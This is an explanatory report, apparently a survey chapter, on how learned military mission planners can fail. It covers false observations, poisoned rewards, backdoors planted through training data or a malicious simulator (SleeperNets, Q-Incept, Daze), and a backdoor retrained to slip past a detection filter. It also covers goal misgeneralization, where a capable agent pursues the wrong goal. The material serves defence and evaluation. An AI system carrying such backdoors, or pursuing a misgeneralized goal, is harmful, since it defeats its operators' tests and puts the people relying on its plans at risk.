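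Even if the resistance was real, it would be of little use. A convoy that always takes the short road earns 7 whatever the sensor reports, while one that follows the sensor earns 1.6 under the worst attack. But the first convoy ignores true alarms too, so an enemy who noticed this could ambush the short road every time and reduce the convoy's reward to −20 without touching the sensor.

A useful planner has to change its plan when the enemy moves and keep it when someone has only altered the data. Some training methods aim for this, with mixed success. Comparing scores before and after an attack can make a poor planner look robust, because an agent that already earns little reward can show only a small drop.

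### One false report at the right moment

Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues (2024) allowed the attacker much less in *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment*. They work at MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, and built a strategy game called CyberStrike. The agent controls four hackers and has to disable a target in a network of eight enemy nodes. Some nodes defend others, and at the start the agent does not know which. A hacker that attacks a defended node is out for the rest of the game, so the agent should first learn which nodes defend which others. One of its hackers can do this safely by eavesdropping. The agent should then work inwards from the undefended nodes.

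The agent's observation consists of 100 numbers, and the attacker could change one of them, once per game. Bissey and colleagues collected 10,000 observations from trained agents and attacked each number in each observation. If an attack changed the agent's action enough, they could play out the rest of the game and count the surviving enemy nodes. They then ranked the 100 numbers by the average harm from changing each one.

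For the DQN agent analysed, eight of the ten numbers that did the most damage when falsified recorded which nodes defended which. The worst was the entry showing whether node 3 defended node 2. Node 3 does defend node 2 in the example network, so an agent that no longer sees this may attack node 2 too early and lose a hacker. A false entry like this is a more realistic threat than a faint pattern across a map, because it looks like any other piece of intelligence and could mislead a human planner too.

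The effect also depended on timing. Changing that entry in one of the first two steps helped the agent, since fewer enemy nodes survived on average than without an attack. Later changes hurt it, most of all at steps 10 and 15. Bissey and colleagues do not establish why the early attacks helped. One possible reason is that the attack only changes the agent's action, and early in the game, when the agent knows little about the network, a different action may be no worse. An attacker without a good simulator would have trouble telling when an attack would do harm.

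Bissey and colleagues also used t-SNE to plot the network's internal activity for each observation, so that similar situations appeared close together. Attacks tended to do more harm in the sparse parts of the plot, and they suggest that the agent had trained less on such situations. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from a plot of one agent, and t-SNE is known to distort how crowded different regions look.

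For a defender, the ranking is probably the most useful part of the study. It could show, before anyone uses a planner, which reports most need confirmation from a second source.

### Does the attacker need the planner's own network?

Both studies gave the attacker a copy of the network, which few enemies would have. Attacks developed on a substitute network can also work. Huang and colleagues found that in Atari games these attacks were weaker against a separately trained policy, and weaker again if that policy was trained with a different algorithm, but they still did significant damage in most games.

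Bissey and colleagues tested whether attacks computed on one CyberStrike agent also worked on others. They used five agents, two of them DQNs and three trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C. The attacker tried to make the agent either do nothing or take the action most associated with defeat. Attacks computed on a DQN and used on that same agent produced the chosen action 45.8 per cent of the time for one DQN and 2.3 per cent for the other. Attacks computed on any other agent never produced the chosen action in a DQN. Against the A2C agents, attacks computed on other agents worked about as often as attacks computed on the victim itself, though both rarely succeeded.

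Two agents that learned the same game with the same algorithm differed about twentyfold in how easily an attacker with full access could steer them. Behzadan and Munir found that more than 70 per cent of false inputs transferred between two policies, but that rate cannot be a general rule. Transfer has to be measured for each planner, and an attack that fails to make the planner take the attacker's chosen action may still disrupt the plan.

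A more reliable approach is to copy the victim. In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded what each unit in a StarCraft II team observed and did, then trained imitations with a multi-agent form of the technique that Corbett proposed for copying a squad leader's plan. They used these imitations to compute the false observations. A separate network learned which unit to target at each step and which action to push it towards, so the attacker altered only one unit's observations at a time.

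| Units in the team | Win rate without attack | One unit's data altered at each step | Random noise in every unit's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 100% | 0% | 6% |
| 24 | 100% | 22% | 16% |
| 27 | 94% | 28% | 23% |

Random noise did a surprising amount of damage here, but it was more than twice as large as the calculated changes and affected the whole team. It was also much easier to notice. On a scale where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms, a detector that looked for abnormal actions scored 0.82 to 0.91 against the noise and 0.36 to 0.59 against the calculated attack. An enemy who can corrupt the whole team's data and does not mind being discovered may not need special knowledge of the planner.

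Chen and colleagues also attacked teams that had trained against a variety of attackers to become more robust. These teams won between 84 and 94 per cent of their battles when not under attack. Under attack, they won none in the two smaller battles, and 24 and 29 per cent in the larger ones. Defended agents can therefore also be vulnerable to false observations, although this tested only one defence. The attacker had a large advantage because it could take control of the victims' units while it learned. In practice, an attacker would need to have the team's policy running in a simulator, or to have captured some of its units.

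*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) removes that advantage. The attacker sees what the units observe but not what they do, and has no simulator. It trains a network to predict each unit's observation from those of its teammates, then alters the observations so that the predictions fail. The units' observations then conflict, so they may, for example, disagree about which enemy is weakest and stop concentrating their fire. In two of six StarCraft battles, this attack did almost as much damage as a white-box attack. As few as 1,000 time steps of recorded observations could be enough to prepare it.

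An attacker who could insert changes without reading any data was less effective, and in three of the six battles was barely more effective than random noise. Andam and colleagues also measured delay, which most studies ignore. In a simple food-gathering game, their attack made the task take up to 285 per cent longer. A convoy delayed that much may fail its mission even if it eventually arrives.

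### From simulators to real operations

Andam and colleagues simply assume that the attacker can change the observations, as do most researchers in this area. Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) study one realistic source of false data, fake satellite-navigation signals, for small drones that broadcast their positions to avoid collisions. A few corrupted broadcasts can make the whole traffic picture unreliable. They derive a formula that approximates the most harmful false picture, so neither an attacker nor a defender preparing for an attack would have to train a network to find it.

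In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) also tested an attack on a real robot. But controlling a robot is very different from planning a mission, and no learned mission planner is publicly known to be in service, so no public experiment has attacked one. Even for air combat, where researchers have worked on learned agents for years, Pierron and Lahire (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, list transfer to real platforms as an open problem.

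Sceptics can reasonably doubt that an enemy would get as far as the attackers in these experiments. Singh (2025) reports RAND's view that such attacks require intimate knowledge of the target and are operationally infeasible to design and deploy. The StarCraft studies weaken the first objection, because Chen and colleagues and Andam and colleagues did severe damage without reading the victims' networks. The second objection still largely holds, because the researchers gave the attacker access to the data in every battle.

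## Can a planner be corrupted while it is being trained?

An attacker can poison a planner months before a mission by corrupting the rewards, demonstrations or simulator from which it learns. The damage remains in the trained policy when it is deployed, so the attacker does not need access to the planner's data during the mission, as they would to falsify its observations.

### False rewards

After an alarm in the convoy problem, the short road is worth −5 on average and the long road 4. An attacker who can alter the scores during training could add 5 to every score for the short road after an alarm and subtract 5 from every score for the long road. The roads would then appear to be worth 0 and −1, so the planner would learn to take the short road towards likely ambushes. With changes of 4, they would appear to be worth −1 and 0, and the planner would still learn to take the long road. The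 attack fails whenever the changes are smaller than 4.5, half the gap between the two roads' true averages.

Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, derived a limit of this kind for problems with many steps. They studied Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state. Their learner minimises costs instead of maximising rewards, but the mathematics is the same. They proved that learning still converges if the false costs are bounded and the same action in the same state always has the same false cost. Engineers watching the training would see the estimates settle as usual, but at the values that would be correct if the false costs were true, and the resulting policy may be the one the attacker wanted.

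The attacker cannot succeed if

‖c̃ − c‖ < (1 − γ) D

Here c is the true costs and c̃ is the false ones, and the left side is the largest change to any single cost. D is the smallest change in the learned values that would make the attacker's policy look best. The convoy makes only one choice, so γ is effectively 0 and the limit equals D, which is 4.5.

Huang and Zhu illustrate the condition with a program that opens or closes a dam's turbine valve at three water levels, with γ = 0.8. When the reservoir is full, the long-run cost is 8.71 with the valve closed and −26.61 with it open (a negative cost is income from electricity), so the program opens it. To make the dam overflow, an attacker has to reverse this gap of 35.32. The two values meet if each moves 17.66 towards the other, so the limit is (1 − 0.8) × 17.66 = 3.532. An attacker who changes every cost by less than that cannot make the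 program learn to keep the valve closed when the reservoir is full.

The limit is conservative. Keeping the valve closed at the true cost of 30 per step gives a long-run total of 150, compared with −26.61 for the best policy. Changing the costs by x moves each total by at most 5x, so the attacker would need an x of about 17.7 to close that gap. But an attacker who can change every cost by any amount can produce any policy. False costs at one water level can also change what the program does at another, so checking only the rewards for the situation where a planner misbehaves could miss the cause. These results apply to a table of values for a limited number of states and do not carry over directly to neural networks.

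An attacker usually needs access to the training software to falsify rewards. But Huang and Zhu point out that if a drone's reward depends on its distance to a destination, measured by satellite navigation, an attacker can falsify the reward without that access by faking the navigation signal.

### Bad examples

Some planners learn partly from human examples, such as the squad leaders' plans that Corbett proposed using. An attacker then needs to control only one of the people who supply the examples, or the archive that holds their plans. If some of the recorded convoys drove past a certain village for no good reason, a planner that imitates them will send convoys past the village too.

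Discarding every suspicious demonstration would waste good data, because an attacker may have changed only a small part of each. *Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) proposed a method that measures how far each part of a demonstration diverges in space and time, discards the parts that appear significantly altered, and learns from the rest. It does this using options, which are small policies that each cover a stretch of the task. If a recorded route had twelve legs and an attacker had diverted two, the planner could still learn from the other ten. In Dasgupta's experiments, this method kept the bad demonstrations from degrading the learner's performance.

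Good military tactics can be unusual too, so this kind of filter might discard a clever flanking route. It might also keep a harmful change that is too small to stand out.

### Backdoors

A planner with a backdoor behaves normally until it observes a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose in advance. It then takes the action the attacker chose, whatever the consequences. The attacker needs access to the training process and, later, a way to make the trigger appear.

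According to *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the first such attack on deep reinforcement learning was TrojDRL (Kiourti and colleagues, 2019). TrojDRL inserts the trigger into a small share of the training observations and, at those steps, sets the reward to +1 if the agent takes the attacker's action and −1 if it does not. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved in *SleeperNets* that fixed rewards like these cannot work for every task. If taking the attacker's action loses the agent 24 points later in the mission, the 2-point difference between the two rewards is too small to make up for it.

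The paper's own attack, also called SleeperNets, changes rewards after an episode is over, when what followed each decision is known. At each poisoned step, it adds a bonus for the action the attacker wants and subtracts the estimated value of what came afterwards. The learning algorithm then adds that future value back, so the two cancel and only the bonus counts. The attack also corrects the reward for the previous step to keep the agent's ordinary behaviour intact.

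Rathbun and colleagues tested SleeperNets on six tasks, including driving, bitcoin trading and Atari games. The poisoned agents took the attacker's action 100 per cent of the time when the trigger appeared, and otherwise achieved at least 96.5 per cent of the clean agents' score. A version of TrojDRL succeeded between 57 and 99.8 per cent of the time. In the trading task, SleeperNets needed to poison only 0.0006 per cent of the training steps.

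SleeperNets can produce extreme rewards, a weakness that defenders can exploit. In the game Q\*bert, where rewards normally lie between 0 and 1, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. A one-line check would catch these, and many training programs already cut off extreme rewards.

*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) introduced Q-Incept, an attack that removes this weakness. Q-Incept searches the agent's stored experience for moments when the agent did well, adds the trigger to the recorded observation, and replaces the recorded action with the one the attacker wants. The agent then learns from false records in which taking the attacker's action when the trigger was present led to a good result. The table gives the success rates of all three attacks when they had to keep rewards within the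 normal range.

| Task | Steps poisoned | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Q-Incept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout (Atari) | 0.1% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Q\*bert (Atari) | 0.3% | 22.5% | 55.6% | 100% |
| Frogger (Atari) | 0.3% | 4.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Computer network defence | 1% | 5.6% | 0.1% | 93.2% |
| Merging onto a motorway | 10% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 61.6% |

Breakout is easy to poison because a player can often stand still for several steps without harm. In network defence, the task most like mission planning, Q-Incept's success fell to 30.6 per cent when it poisoned 0.5 per cent of steps instead of 1 per cent. Backdoors are evidently harder to plant where a single wrong action does harm, but a planner's designers cannot rely on that for protection.

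### Why ordinary tests miss them

A performance test measures the average score over many missions, and these attacks are designed not to change that score. If a trigger appears by chance in one mission in a million, the chance of seeing it at least once in 10,000 test missions is about 1 per cent. If it did appear, and sent one convoy into an ambush instead of down a clear road, the average score would fall by only 0.003.

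However, the enemy can produce the trigger at will. In the BACKDOORL attack, the trigger is a sequence of moves by the opponent, so the attacker needs no access to the planner's data after training. Yu and colleagues tested it in a game in which one simulated robot tries to get past another, and the victim's win rate fell from 48.7 to 18.3 per cent. A military equivalent might be a few vehicles driving in a prearranged pattern.

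### A malicious simulator

All these backdoor attacks require deep access to the victim's training. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* what a simulator's developer could do without seeing or changing any rewards. Simulators often only receive actions and return the next state, while the customer's software calculates the reward.

The Daze attack occasionally adds the trigger to the state the simulator returns. If the agent responds with the attacker's chosen action, the simulator ignores it and lets the agent choose again without the trigger, so the response doesn't lower the agent's score. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its next few actions with random ones. Random actions nearly always score badly, so the agent learns to choose the attacker's action whenever it sees the trigger, using only the customer's own scores.

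Rathbun and colleagues prove that, if acting at random is never the best strategy, every optimal policy in the doctored simulator responds to the trigger and is also optimal for the real task. Training the planner better therefore does not remove the backdoor. With 1 per cent of steps poisoned, Daze succeeded between 92 and 99 per cent of the time in three simulated robot tasks. In four Atari games, it succeeded at least 97.6 per cent of the time with 0.3 per cent of steps poisoned.

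The backdoors also worked on real robots. A wheeled robot normally crossed an intersection safely, but when the trigger appeared it accelerated into another robot. A robot waiter turned sharply and dropped the ball it was carrying. These physical runs were demonstrations, and the success rates of 92 and 93 per cent for the two tasks come from simulation. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) measured success on a physical navigation robot, with 5 per cent of training poisoned. An older attack, BadRL, worked 57 per cent of the time, partly because a printed trigger changes only some of what the robot senses. A new attack designed for this limited effect did better, and its robot still reached the goal in 89.1 per cent of trials without the trigger.

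Planners trained in simulation are especially exposed to this kind of supplier. AGAMOTTO, for example, depends on a commercial game engine. A military simulator also contains threat data, such as the ranges of enemy missiles and the chance that a radar will detect an aircraft. If someone changes a missile's range from 40 kilometres to 30, the planner will learn routes that pass 35 kilometres away, and those routes will appear safe in every test in the same simulator. The attacker needs no trigger and no knowledge of machine learning. None of these experiments altered military threat data, so they don't measure how much harm this would do.

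### Defences and their limits

The simplest protection is to control what goes into training. Rathbun and colleagues recommend isolated training systems that attackers cannot easily reach. A provenance check, such as a cryptographic signature on each file, would expose later tampering with the threat data. As with signed sensor messages, a signature does not help if the original data is false, and a malicious developer would sign a malicious simulator. Against Daze, Rathbun and colleagues advise using simulators whose code the customer can inspect. They warn that inspection can miss the attack because it resembles domain randomisation, the common practice of varying a simulator's conditions to make policies more adaptable.

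Another approach is to assume that some of the data may be bad and limit its influence. The trainers divide recorded missions into, say, 101 separate groups, train one policy on each, and let the policies vote. This form of robust aggregation provides a certified bound on how many corrupted records a decision can withstand. If 70 policies choose the long road and 31 choose the short one, an attacker has to change at least 20 votes to reverse the decision. Each mission record affects only one policy, so corrupting 19 records cannot change the result, no matter how the attacker alters them.

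A drawback is that each policy learns from about 1 per cent of the data. The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time, and does not ensure that the decision was good. The method suits demonstrations and other fixed records much better than simulated experience, because a corrupt simulator would affect all 101 policies at once.

Other defences look for a backdoor in the finished planner. In 2022, Bharti and colleagues published a filter with a mathematical guarantee. It compares observations with clean examples and removes whatever does not fit, ideally including the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues found that it cut Q-Incept's success rate to 18 per cent in Q\*bert. They then ran the filter, saw that it left a trace of the trigger, and trained the backdoor to respond to that trace. After that, no setting of the filter stopped the attack without ruining the agent's score. The guarantee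 did not apply because the attack violated its assumptions.

BehaviorGuard monitors the planner's actions instead of looking for triggers. It first records how likely the policy is to choose each action in clean runs. In use, it measures how far the current probabilities differ from that record. If the difference is abnormally large for five steps in a row, it replaces the policy's action half of the time with the one the policy usually took at that point in an episode. In Breakout, a backdoor had cut the average score from 445 to 33, and BehaviorGuard raised it to 518. Another method, SHINE, which reconstructs the trigger and retrains the policy, reached 571 but took almost seven hours, compared with 35 minutes for BehaviorGuard. Against backdoors planted with normal-looking rewards, BehaviorGuard restored performance fully, while SHINE restored only about 72 per cent of it.

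A mission planner would be harder to protect this way. The five-step delay makes sense in a video game, but a planner that chooses a road once would have sent the convoy before the guard reacted. Replacing an action with the usual one for that moment also assumes that missions unfold in similar ways. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that new opponents may require recalibration. They have not tested the guard against attackers who deliberately keep their backdoor's behaviour close to normal, or against Daze. Calibrating the guard also requires clean runs, which a customer cannot get if their only simulator is malicious.

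## Why does learning from experience fail in unfamiliar situations?

The convoy policy that drove into a flood failed even though nobody had tampered with its training or inputs. Training corrects a policy only in the situations the simulator produces. In any other situation, the network still outputs an action, but no reward has shaped that output. A policy that stopped at flooded roads could have earned the same score on every simulated mission, so training had no basis for selecting it over the one that drove in.

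Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system encounters in training and those it encounters in use. The flood is an extreme case, but a policy can also fail on new missions of the same kind it trained on.

### Perfect in training, wrong in use

Suppose a convoy has to cross a river by one of two bridges. Rain has closed one, and an aerial photograph shows which. The planner gets +10 for choosing the open bridge and −20 for choosing the closed one, because the convoy gets stuck. It can choose from the photograph, or it can first send a scout, who always finds the open bridge but lowers the score by 1.

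The planner trains on 50 valleys, replaying each one thousands of times, until its network reads all 50 photographs correctly. Trusting the photograph then earns 10 in every training valley and scouting earns 9, so the planner learns never to send a scout, and no policy could do better in any of these valleys.

In new valleys, the network reads only 80 per cent of the photographs correctly. The policy now earns 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, while a planner that always scouted would still earn 9. Trusting the photograph is better only if 10q − 20(1 − q) is more than 9, where q is the share of new photographs that the network reads correctly, so q must be above 96.7 per cent. The problem does not show up in the training score, and more training on the same 50 valleys would only reinforce the policy's tendency not to scout.

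### Uncertainty as a hidden state

The bridge problem is modelled on one in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, by Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021). In their version, a robot searching for the otters in an unfamiliar zoo can either read a map or peek through the windows. They use it to argue that limited experience turns a fully observed problem into a partially observed one.

Many rules for reading photographs fit the 50 training valleys but give different answers for the 51st. The planner cannot tell which rule is correct, so in a new valley the correct rule acts as a hidden part of the state, even though the photograph contains everything the planner needs and formally nothing is hidden.

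To make this precise, Ghosh and colleagues start with a probability for every Markov decision process that might describe the world, then update these probabilities using the training data D. A new mission is then equivalent to a game in which someone draws one process M at random from the updated probabilities and keeps it secret until the mission ends. They call this game the epistemic POMDP. A policy's expected return on the new mission is

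J(π) = E[ J_M(π) | D ]

which is its average return over all the processes that the training data leaves possible. The equation holds if the starting probabilities were right.

The best policy therefore usually needs a memory, because events early in a mission give clues about which process is the real one. It may also take actions that would be wrong if the process were known, whichever process it was. For example, sending a scout is worthwhile only because the planner does not know the correct way to read the photographs. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the training missions cover every possible situation, so it eliminates such precautions as unnecessary.

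Ghosh and colleagues showed this with a game in which an agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses what it is until it gets the answer right, losing a point for each wrong guess. An agent trained as a deep Q-network either got a new picture right at once or repeated the same wrong guess for the rest of the game. Agents that guessed at random after a first mistake, or eliminated options one by one, did just as well in training and better on new pictures.

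Suppose the evidence makes a picture 80 per cent likely to be a coat and 20 per cent likely to be a shirt. A policy that guesses "coat" first and then, if that is wrong, "shirt" needs 1.2 guesses on average. A policy with no memory of its earlier guesses does best by choosing each answer with a probability proportional to the square root of its likelihood. In this case it guesses "coat" two-thirds of the time and needs 1.8 guesses on average. A policy that always guesses "coat" never finishes the game when the picture is a shirt, which happens one time in five.

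Their proposed remedy, LEEP, trains several policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises them for disagreeing. The combined policy can still choose any action that at least one of them favours. With four policies, LEEP beat PPO on new levels in three of four video games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training and ended below the untrained policy's. LEEP avoided this decline. Ghosh and colleagues describe four policies as a crude approximation of all the possibilities consistent with the training data.

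### Tests on levels the agent has never seen

For years, researchers commonly tested agents on the same game levels they had trained on. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. CoinRun generates new levels automatically, so researchers can test agents on levels held back from training. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by the better of two network designs.

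| Levels available for training | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited (about 2 million seen) | 98.1% | 98.3% |

An agent trained on 100 levels performs better in training than one trained on two million, but fails a third of new levels. The number of training levels needed to perform well on new ones depends on the task. In a simple maze game, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2 per cent of those but only 87.5 per cent of new ones.

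*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to 16 games, known together as Procgen, and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. The researchers also trained agents on levels that always came in the same order. These agents became competent at the early levels, but when the order was made random, it became clear that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. A planner trained on a few scripted wargames could give the same false impression of progress.

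Studies of mission planning seldom test planners in unfamiliar situations. In *Leveraging High-Fidelity Digital Models and Reinforcement Learning for Mission Engineering*, Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026) trained a planner to direct two firefighting aircraft against a simulated version of the 2025 Palisades fire in California. Every ten minutes it chose one of 24 tactics for each aircraft. Over the last 1,000 of its 3,000 training fires, it scored 0.911 on average on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.755 for random tactics. The wind varied between fires, so the planner did learn to handle some uncertainty. But every fire burned in the same region, the planner had perfect information, and its score came from the training fires, so its performance in an unfamiliar region is unknown.

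*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports similar results for language models. Agents trained by reinforcement learning in one environment improved greatly there, but by only 3.32 and 3.44 points on average in other environments, and in some they got worse. The two models tested had 3 and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than today's frontier models, so these figures may not apply to the systems that armed forces are now adopting.

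How a planner represents the world also affects how well its learning transfers. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out conditions under which an agent can handle larger tasks than any it trained on. In the paper's example, the agent's internal model does not depend on the agent's position in a grid or its distance from the goal. By contrast, AGAMOTTO's agent observes only coordinates, so what it learns in one village may be tied to that village's place on the map.

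### Skilful pursuit of the wrong goal

When an agent fails on a new level of a video game, it usually looks incompetent, for example by falling into a pit. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can also keep its skills and use them to pursue the wrong goal. They trained agents on levels of the game CoinRun where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going right and getting the coin earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents avoided obstacles as well as before but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

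In another experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They usually chose the gem, 89 per cent of the time by one count. This was a mistake if the designers wanted the agents to seek lines rather than yellow objects, but the training reward did not distinguish between those goals.

If every simulated convoy delivers to a base at the northern end of a valley, a planner may learn to send convoys north rather than to the base. If the base then moved, the planner would still route convoys skilfully around ambushes, but to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues consider this kind of failure potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do much more harm.

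Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem, but that share is not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested three maze games, varying the share of levels in which the right and wrong goals led to different behaviour. Ordinary training needed about 1 per cent of such levels in one game and about 10 per cent in the other two.

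They also proved why rare exceptions in training may not help. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the base moves in one of every 1,000 simulated missions. A policy that always drives north then loses at most 0.001 on average. Real training never finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.001 of the best possible score, it may well stop at this policy.

### Why the gap is wider in war

CoinRun's designers could generate millions of levels of the real game, but the designers of a mission planner have no comparable supply of real data. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026) note in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* that data from real aircraft is scarce, costly and often classified.

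Artificial data is a poor substitute for recorded flights. Dantas and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce a Brazilian Air Force pilot's control movements, using 30 recordings of the pilot flying an attack manoeuvre in a simulator. When the networks had a full set of flight measurements, adding computer-generated flights made every network worse. The simplest network explained 73 per cent of the variation in the pilot's movements without artificial flights, but only 40 per cent with 150 of them. The artificial flights helped that network only when it lacked some of the measurements.

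*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) divides the difference between a simulator and reality into gaps in observation, action, transition and reward. A convoy planner could face all four. The real sensor may be less accurate than the simulated one, drivers may misread an order, a bridge may collapse under a lorry, and late supplies may do more harm than the designers assumed.

Combat simulators also leave out much of what soldiers do. *BVR Sim* (2026), which describes an air-combat simulator for training agents, lists electronic warfare, communications, terrain masking, weather and detailed countermeasures as incomplete. In AGAMOTTO's simulator, according to Corbett, a squad cannot send a few soldiers ahead to check a road or confirm where the enemy is. This omission is especially serious given the argument by Ghosh and colleagues, because scouting is how a real squad deals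 with uncertainty, and an agent cannot learn to scout in a simulator that leaves scouting out.

Agents may also learn to exploit features that exist only in the simulator. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that such agents can do very well in simulation but behave poorly and unpredictably on a real network.

Simulated enemies are often too predictable as well. In another experiment by Dantas and colleagues, two learning aircraft fought two opponents that followed fixed rules. Fighter pilots who watched recordings recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training, but the team warns that the learned policy may have adapted too closely to these predictable opponents. A real enemy can also search for situations the planner handles badly.

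These problems grow with the scope of the task. Bunch and colleagues concluded that larger applications of reinforcement learning need more data, and that the US Department of Defense may not be able to supply enough for anything but narrow tasks. Simulation models also become larger, and the training problem becomes harder to define precisely. They found published solutions to individual difficulties, but none that dealt with everything a broad military application would probably face. Five yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a bridge is open, give 32 combinations, and 20 give more than a million. A network that generalises well does not have to be trained on every combination, but its designers still need to test whether it generalises well.

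### Varying the simulator

The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator during training so that the policy does not rely on any single version of it. *GzDRL* (2026) trained two policies for a simulated drone that had to balance a pole, one with fixed physics and the other with the drone's mass, inertia and motor response varying by up to 10 per cent. The policy from randomised training scored slightly lower during training (398 against 428), but it averaged 643 over 1,000 test runs with varied physics, compared with 440 for the other policy. The test varied the same kinds of property as the randomised training, so it does not show how either policy would cope with a change the designers had not considered.

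Randomisation can also produce a compromise that suits no situation well. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that it often leads to suboptimal behaviour in individual environments, and recommends telling the policy which conditions it faces. This works for conditions the planner can observe, such as the weather, but the planner seldom knows the enemy's intentions.

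A wide range of simulators also weakens the mathematical guarantees. According to *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), the known limit on how much performance a policy can lose when it moves to the real world grows in proportion to N³ log N, where N is the number of candidate simulators. Doubling the number of simulators therefore raises this limit more than eightfold. The paper studies a method that uses real data to focus on the plausible simulators, but many military tasks have almost no such data.

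### Choosing scenarios that expose mistakes

Random variation wastes effort on scenarios the planner already handles well. A second program can instead look for scenarios with high regret, the difference between the best possible return and the return the policy achieves:

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here θ is a scenario and V is the expected return. The policy that always drives north has no regret when the base is in the north and high regret when it is elsewhere. The program would therefore keep moving the base until the planner learned to look for it.

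Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if this process comes within a small amount ε of its ideal result, the policy's return is within ε of the best achievable on every mix of scenarios, provided the policy can observe which scenario it is in. In their experiments, these methods usually handled much rarer exceptions than domain randomisation did. The most advanced version worked in all three games even when only one training level in 100,000 distinguished the right goal from the wrong one.

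However, that version used an algorithm to calculate the best possible score for each maze, which nobody can do for a battle. The practical alternative is to use the agent's highest score so far in each scenario. If the agent has never done well in a scenario, the estimated regret looks small and the program ignores that scenario. In one of the games, this made the most flexible method do worse than domain randomisation. The guarantee also covers only scenarios that the simulator can represent, so no such method could teach AGAMOTTO's squad to scout.

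### Retraining, adapting and detecting the unfamiliar

A planner retrained for each mission, as in AGAMOTTO, no longer has to generalise from one mission to another. It still has to generalise from the simulator to the battlefield, and from the enemy positions the leader expects to the actual ones. Retraining also leaves little time to test the new policy.

Alternatively, a planner can adapt during the mission. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) shows mathematically why this can help. For some collections of systems, no fixed linear rule based only on the present state can keep every system stable, but a rule that also uses recent history can. Similarly, a driver whose steering might be reversed has no safe fixed response to a bend, but can learn which way the lorry turns by moving the wheel slightly. Such adaptation needs feedback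 before a mistake becomes fatal. A convoy that finds a bridge closed can turn back and try the other one, but a convoy that drives into an ambush may not survive to change its route.

A planner could also detect that it is in an unfamiliar situation and ask a person for help. The best military evidence on detection comes from cybersecurity. *Distributional Shift in Cybersecurity Datasets* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024), a companion to the RAND mission-planning study by Scholl and colleagues, found that distribution shift significantly limits systems that look for network intrusions and malicious software. It recommends measuring how quickly a system's performance declines as its training data ages, to estimate how long the system can be used before it needs complete retraining.

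They also recommend standard statistical checks such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible value, this test compares the shares of training and recent readings that fall below it, then reports the largest difference. With 100 recent readings and a very large training set, a difference of more than about 14 percentage points would arise by chance only 5 per cent of the time. With ten readings, the threshold is about 41 points. The test therefore works well for a network that produces thousands of records an hour, but with data from only ten missions, it would detect only a drastic change in a planner's conditions.

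### When broad training works

The case against learned planners is weaker than these failures suggest. In CoinRun, the performance gap between training levels and new levels disappeared when agents trained on an unlimited supply of levels. Scholl and colleagues found that trained policies could have the advantage when threats changed. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes policies trained in varied simulations that then worked on real machines, including one that flew a quadrotor.

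One example is a robot hand that OpenAI trained in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. OpenAI widened the range of simulated conditions as the policy improved, and the policy then worked on a physical cube. The policy had a memory, and OpenAI reported signs that it adapted to the real hand as it worked. This is the kind of adaptation that Ghosh and colleagues argue is needed, and it emerged from broad training without anyone programming it.

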